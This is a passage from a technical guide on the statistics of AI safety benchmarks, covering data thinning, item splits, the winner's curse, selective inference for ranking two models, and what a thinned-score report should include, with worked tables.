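| Thresholdout with a budget of one | About 1.1 million |

These are worst-case figures, and both methods can work with much less data, as the simulation with 10,000 records shows. But no theorem guarantees that a benchmark of 100 items stays reliable through twenty rounds of tuning. The Ladder also becomes weaker when one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a data requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with several teams submitting separately would have the same problem.

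Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions where participants have the test questions and only the answers are secret. A safety benchmark has to keep the prompts themselves secret, because anyone who reads a harmful request knows that the safe response is to refuse it.

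## Deciding whether the gap is tolerable

Whether a thinning gap is small enough to ignore depends on what the score is for. A gap that doesn't change the ranking of two models can still be a serious error in one model's reported unsafe rate. The same issue comes up in randomized experiments, where *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates picking the best option from estimating how good the picked option is, and finds that the best correction for selection bias depends on the decision-maker's objective.

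### Estimating the gap

A tester can estimate the gap from the full data for any score computed directly from the unsafe answers. The tester thins the data many times with different seeds, averages the score over the first parts, and subtracts the full-data score. Averaged over possible datasets, this difference equals the thinning gap. To estimate the differential gap, the tester does the same for a second model and subtracts one difference from the other. Because the calculation uses the full data, the tester should do it after the check is finished, or on results from an older test.

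This doesn't work for the error of a statistical model. That case needs a bound instead, because nobody can compute the model's full-data error without knowing the true unsafe rates.

### A test for each purpose

For a ranking, let D be the expected difference between two models' full-data scores, and G the differential gap. The expected difference on the thinned part is D + G. If G has the same sign as D, the lead widens. If it has the opposite sign, the order holds only if G is smaller in magnitude than D. With a lead of 5 points, an opposing gap of 2 points leaves a lead of 3, but a gap of 6 points reverses the order, as happened to Models A and B between ten runs and five.

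This preserves only the expected order of the models. If the remaining lead is 3 points and its standard error on the thinned part is 2.5 points, the wrong model will still come first by chance about 12% of the time.

For a pass/fail threshold, the gap must be smaller than the margin between the model's expected score and the threshold, and the remaining margin must be large compared with the noise. Suppose a model passes if at most 20 of 100 prompts produce any unsafe answer in ten runs, and its expected full-data score is 26%. A gap of −4 points reduces the margin from 6 points to 2, so the model still fails on average, at 22%. But if the prompts are random draws, its chance of passing by luck rises from about 10% to about 37%.

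For an absolute rate, the gap must be small compared with the standard error. The table shows how often two kinds of statement are correct when the gap makes the score too low and the tester doesn't adjust for it:

| Gap, in standard errors | 95% interval contains the true rate | True rate is below the 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 87% |
| 1 | 83% | 74% |
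| 2 | 48% | 36% |

Safety claims often take the form of an upper limit ("at most 5% of answers are unsafe"), and a downward gap damages these more than it damages two-sided intervals. A quarter of a standard error is a reasonable tolerance. This tolerance is harder to meet as a benchmark grows, because more prompts reduce the standard error but not the gap. If the standard error is 4 points, a 1-point gap is a quarter of it, but with 16 times as many prompts the same gap is a full standard error.

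To choose between statistical models, the tester can use the upper bound on the gap from *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, ((1 − ε)/ε) · γ² · d, averaged over categories. Gaps are never negative in the setting of that result, so only the loser's gap can have created the winner's lead. If the winner's expected lead on the thinned data is larger than the loser's bound, the winner also has the smaller error on the full data.

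The earlier choice between separate category rates and one pooled rate fails this test. The separate rates have γ = 1, and their bound is larger than the pooled rate's lead at every split fraction:

| ε | Lead of the pooled rate | Bound for the separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00110 | 0.00180 |
| 0.6 | 0.00050 | 0.00120 |
| 0.7 | 0.00007 | 0.00077 |
| 0.8 | −0.00025 | 0.00045 |

The table also shows why the tester should repeat the comparison at several values of ε. The pooled rate's lead shrinks as ε rises and then reverses, a sign that the choice at ε = 0.5 would be wrong for the full data. Repetition matters most for models with many coefficients, because the bound leaves out the error from estimating them. With only a dozen categories, noise may hide the trend, so even a steady lead is limited evidence that the choice is right for the full data.

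### Two models on 100 prompts

Suppose a tester runs two AI models ten times each on the same 100 prompts, the size of SimpleSafetyTests, for which AIMS lists results from 81 models. For each prompt, the tester subtracts one model's unsafe rate from the other's. The true differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 across prompts. A difference measured from one run of each model varies around that prompt's true difference with a standard deviation of 0.35.

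The variance formula that Zhou and colleagues use for one model's score also works for the difference between two:

variance = (0.20² + 0.35² / runs) / prompts

| Data used | Standard error | Smallest lead that is significant at the 95% level | Chance of ranking the less safe model first if the true lead is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 2.3 points | 4.5 points | 9% |
| Half the runs | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | 12% |
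| Half the prompts | 3.2 points | 6.3 points | 18% |

Run noise is only 23% of the full-data variance (0.01225 / 0.05225). The other 77% comes from which prompts are in the benchmark, and it stays in both parts when the tester splits the runs. This limits the benefit of splitting the runs, even though doing so seems to lose much less precision than splitting the prompts.

Suppose the two models are equally safe over all prompts of this kind. On the full data, the one that looks safer leads by 1.8 points on average, purely by luck. If the tester picks the winner on five of the runs and measures its lead on the other five, the lead still averages 1.3 points, so about 70% of the inflation remains. With an item split, it would average zero. (The 1.8 is 0.80 standard errors, the average size of a normal error. The 1.3 is 0.80 times the covariance of the two parts, 4.0, divided by the first part's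 standard error, 2.5.)

Whether those 1.3 points are an error depends on whether the claim is about these 100 prompts, on which the winner really is slightly safer, or about the wider population of similar prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on the listed items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar items "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, a summary on NIST's website, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

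If the measured lead is 4 points, it is 3.6 standard errors from zero when only run noise is included, which is strong evidence of a lead on these prompts. It is only 1.7 standard errors from zero when item noise is included too, so the lead might not hold on other prompts.

Wang's example of a case where only the listed items matter is a driving test with published questions. A safety equivalent would be a set of prompts that caused past incidents and that every new version must handle. Most safety benchmarks are meant to represent a wider class of requests, so their users need the larger standard error.

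The 23% depends on the ratio of the standard deviation across prompts to the single-run standard deviation. If that ratio were only one sixth, as in Wang's comparison of two training runs, run noise would be 78% of the variance. Splitting the runs would then cut the winner's average lucky lead from 1.0 to 0.2 points. The tester should estimate both standard deviations before choosing a split.

The two standard deviations also show whether to spend more on runs or on prompts. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per prompt that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

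runs = √[(run variance × cost of a prompt) / (item variance × cost of a run)]

Here, ten runs per prompt would be the best choice if writing and checking a new prompt cost about 33 times as much as running it once on both models. If a new prompt costs less than that, the tester would gain more from adding prompts than from running the existing ones ten times.

### Correcting for the choice without a split

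The earlier correction that cuts off a normal distribution at the runner-up's score is an example of conditional selective inference, which uses all the data for both the choice and the estimate. With two models, it works as follows:

1. The tester states the selection rule, here that the model with the lower measured unsafe rate wins.
2. Under this rule, the winner's measured lead is always positive. Its distribution is therefore a normal distribution with everything below zero removed.
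3. For each possible true lead, the tester calculates how unusual the measured lead would be under that distribution. The 95% interval contains every true lead for which the measured one is not among the most extreme 2.5% at either end.

With the full-data standard error of 2.3 points, the intervals are:

| Measured lead | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −3.5 to 5.5 | −18.5 to 5.1 |
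| 4 points | −0.5 to 8.5 | −1.9 to 8.5 |
| 8 points | 3.5 to 12.5 | 3.5 to 12.5 |

A large lead needs almost no correction, because the same model would have won in nearly any repeat of the test. A small lead produces a very wide interval, because even a model far more dangerous than its rival could have a measured lead of 1 point. Such a model would seldom win, but when it did, its lead would usually be tiny.

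An item split gives an interval about 12.7 points wide, whatever the measured lead. The conditional interval is narrower for a 4-point lead, at 10.3 points, but nearly twice as wide for a 1-point lead. A tester who expects a small lead should therefore prefer the item split.

Adding some randomness to the choice avoids the very wide intervals. One way to do this is data carving, in which the tester makes the choice using part of the data and then draws conclusions from all of it, correcting for the choice. Neufeld and colleagues note that carving is strictly more powerful than an ordinary sample split, but each selection rule needs its own calculation and software is not readily available.

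Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, pick the winner by a weighted lottery that strongly favours the best scores. The user caps how much quality the lottery may lose on average. With twenty versions and a cap of 0.1 standard deviations of their scores, a version trailing the leader by that amount has one twentieth of the leader's chance of being picked. In a simulation with normally distributed data, an older conditional method gave intervals 496% longer than the lottery method's. Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to the lottery method's, but picked clearly worse winners.

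### Comparing the options

| Option | What it holds out | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning runs | Run noise | Several runs per prompt, and a noisier choice and check | The claim is about other prompts, or the runs are not independent |
| Thinning category averages | The noise included in the standard error | Added noise, and a gap for fitted models | The standard error is wrong, or unsafe answers are rare |
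| Item split | Run noise and item noise | Fewer prompts in each part | A category is tiny, or near-copies land on both sides |
| Cross-validation | Each group of items in turn | Repeated fitting, and no simple standard error | The tester needs one sealed check of a final choice |
| Conditional selective inference | Nothing, but it corrects for the choice | A special calculation, and wide intervals in a close race | The choice followed no exact rule |
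| New private items | Run noise, item noise and direct leaks | Writing, checking and protecting the prompts | The new items differ in difficulty, or leak later |
| No split | Nothing | Nothing | Someone used the scores to choose or fit something |

Neufeld and colleagues compared several of these methods in a simulation that sorted observations into groups and estimated each group's average. An item split sometimes left no held-out observations in a group, which made the confidence interval infinitely wide. A tester who picks out a small hazard category could have the same problem. Thinning always leaves a fixed share of the information about each category in the held-out part.

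Thinning depends more on its assumptions, though. In a test on real data, Neufeld and colleagues split 1,000 blood cells of a single type into two artificial groups and looked for genes that differed between them. Few such genes should exist, but tests on the thinned data gave too many small p-values. Neufeld and colleagues think the gene counts probably didn't follow the assumed distribution, which would have left the two parts of the thinned data dependent.

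NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, launched in July 2026, is an official example of how to organise testing on private items. It runs volunteers' models on unseen data in a sealed environment to reduce the risk of contamination. Its first three tasks involve image analysis, so it doesn't yet provide safety scores for language models.

It is often better not to split the data. If the tester fixed the models, prompts, metric and any pass mark before seeing the results, the scores did not influence the choice of what to test. The full-data score and its ordinary standard error are then valid, and a split would only add noise. In the two-model case, a tester who planned to compare the new model with the old one can report the difference with an interval of ±4.5 points, whichever model scores higher.

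The same is true if the developer chose the version using a different set of prompts. But a tester who plans many comparisons and highlights the most striking one is still choosing based on the results.

### The case for accepting a small bias

When data are scarce, splitting them can lead to unsafe decisions. Holding out half the prompts gives the tester an unbiased estimate of how dangerous the chosen model is, but leaves only the other half for choosing it. In the two-model case with a true lead of 3 points, this raises the chance of picking the more dangerous model from 9% to 18%.

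An unbiased score can also be further from the truth than a biased one. Suppose several equally safe versions have independent, normally distributed errors, and the developer reports the score of the version that scores best. With up to five versions, the full-data score has a smaller root mean squared error than the score on the held-out half of an item split, even though the winner's curse biases the full-data score. With six or more, the held-out score has the smaller error. With twenty, the root mean squared error is 1.9 full-data standard errors for the full-data score and 1.4 for the held-out score.

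Some biases are also conservative. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who has picked the best of several models on a test set and wants to know whether an update improves on it. Luck has inflated the old model's score, which makes a bad update harder to approve. Reusing the old model's answers also saves money, since 256 new answers provide 256 comparisons instead of 128.

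Chen and Li count the items that the update fixes and the items that it breaks. They then calculate the probability of getting at least that many fixes if each changed item were equally likely to be fixed or broken, and approve the update if that probability is at most 5%. They would approve an update that fixes 12 items and breaks 3, where the probability is 1.8%, but not one that fixes 10 and breaks 5, where it is 15%.

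If an update is no improvement, this rule provably approves it at most 5% of the time, even if the candidate models tend to fail on the same items. The proof assumes that the items are drawn at random and that the developer fixed the procedure for updating the model before seeing the test scores. Two experiments, one on word forms and one on classifying customers' requests, did not show that the method beats a fresh test with the same budget. The method is therefore mainly useful as proof that reusing data can be safe when the bias makes approval harder.

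### The case against it in safety work

Root mean squared error penalizes an unsafe rate equally whether it is 3 points too low or 3 points too high. The two errors have very different consequences for a developer deciding whether to release a model. An overestimate may delay the release or lead to unnecessary safety work, while an underestimate may expose users to a hazard that nobody is looking for.

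Suppose one score is on average 2 points too low, with a standard error of 2.3 points, and another is unbiased, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The biased score has the smaller root mean squared error, 3.0 against 3.2. But if harm is proportional to the size of the error, the unbiased score has the lower expected harm once a point of understatement is about 7% more harmful than a point of overstatement. If it is nine times as harmful, the biased score's expected harm is 60% higher than the unbiased score's.

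A tester who knew the bias was exactly 2 points could subtract it and keep the smaller standard error. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well the tester knows the bias. The estimate from repeated splits may be good enough to correct a score's thinning gap. The winner's curse is harder to correct because its size depends on how much the candidates really differ, which is what the test is meant to measure. In the two-model case, it inflates the winner's lead by 1.8 points if the models are equally safe and by almost nothing if one is 8 points safer.

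A bias that is small on average can also be large in a single hazard category. An average gap of 1 point across 12 categories could come from a 12-point gap in one category and no gap in the others. Shrinkage also tends to understate the rate in an unusually dangerous category. The tester should therefore apply the tolerance tests to each category that could block a release, as well as to the average.

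In safety work, a tester can usually accept a bias that makes models look more dangerous, if the false alarms are tolerable. A bias that makes them look safer is acceptable only if the tester can estimate it well enough to subtract it, or can show that it is too small to change the decision. Otherwise, the tester is better off using an item split or new prompts, despite the lower precision.

### What to report

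Readers can judge a thinned score only if they know how the tester produced it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. For a thinned benchmark, a report should give at least the following details, shown here with hypothetical results for the two-model case:

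| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Split fraction ε | 0.5, with five runs per prompt in each part |
| Repeats | One split |
| Seed | 4127, fixed before the test |
| Metric | Difference in average unsafe rate |
| Assumed variance | None needed for the split; standard deviations of 0.20 between prompts and 0.35 per run for the standard errors |
| First-part lead, used to choose | 5.2 points |
| Second-part lead, used to check | 3.4 points |
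| Full-data lead | 4.3 points |

If the tester also publishes the original results, readers can check whether other seeds would have led to a different choice.

Reports of the metric should state which prompts the claim covers. In the example, the second-part lead is significant at the 95% level for these 100 prompts, where its standard error is 1.6 points, but not for prompts of this kind in general, where its standard error is 2.5 points.

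If the tester thinned a category average, the report should state the variance used for the added noise, how the tester estimated it, and which sources of error it includes. Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing the run and item components of the variance with every score and suggest a pilot with two or three runs per item to estimate them.

The report should include the full-data score alongside the thinned ones. The full-data score is more precise when selection had little effect, and a large difference between them may be a sign of a thinning gap or a lucky choice. The report should say that the full-data score influenced the choice, so that readers don't mistake it for an independent check.
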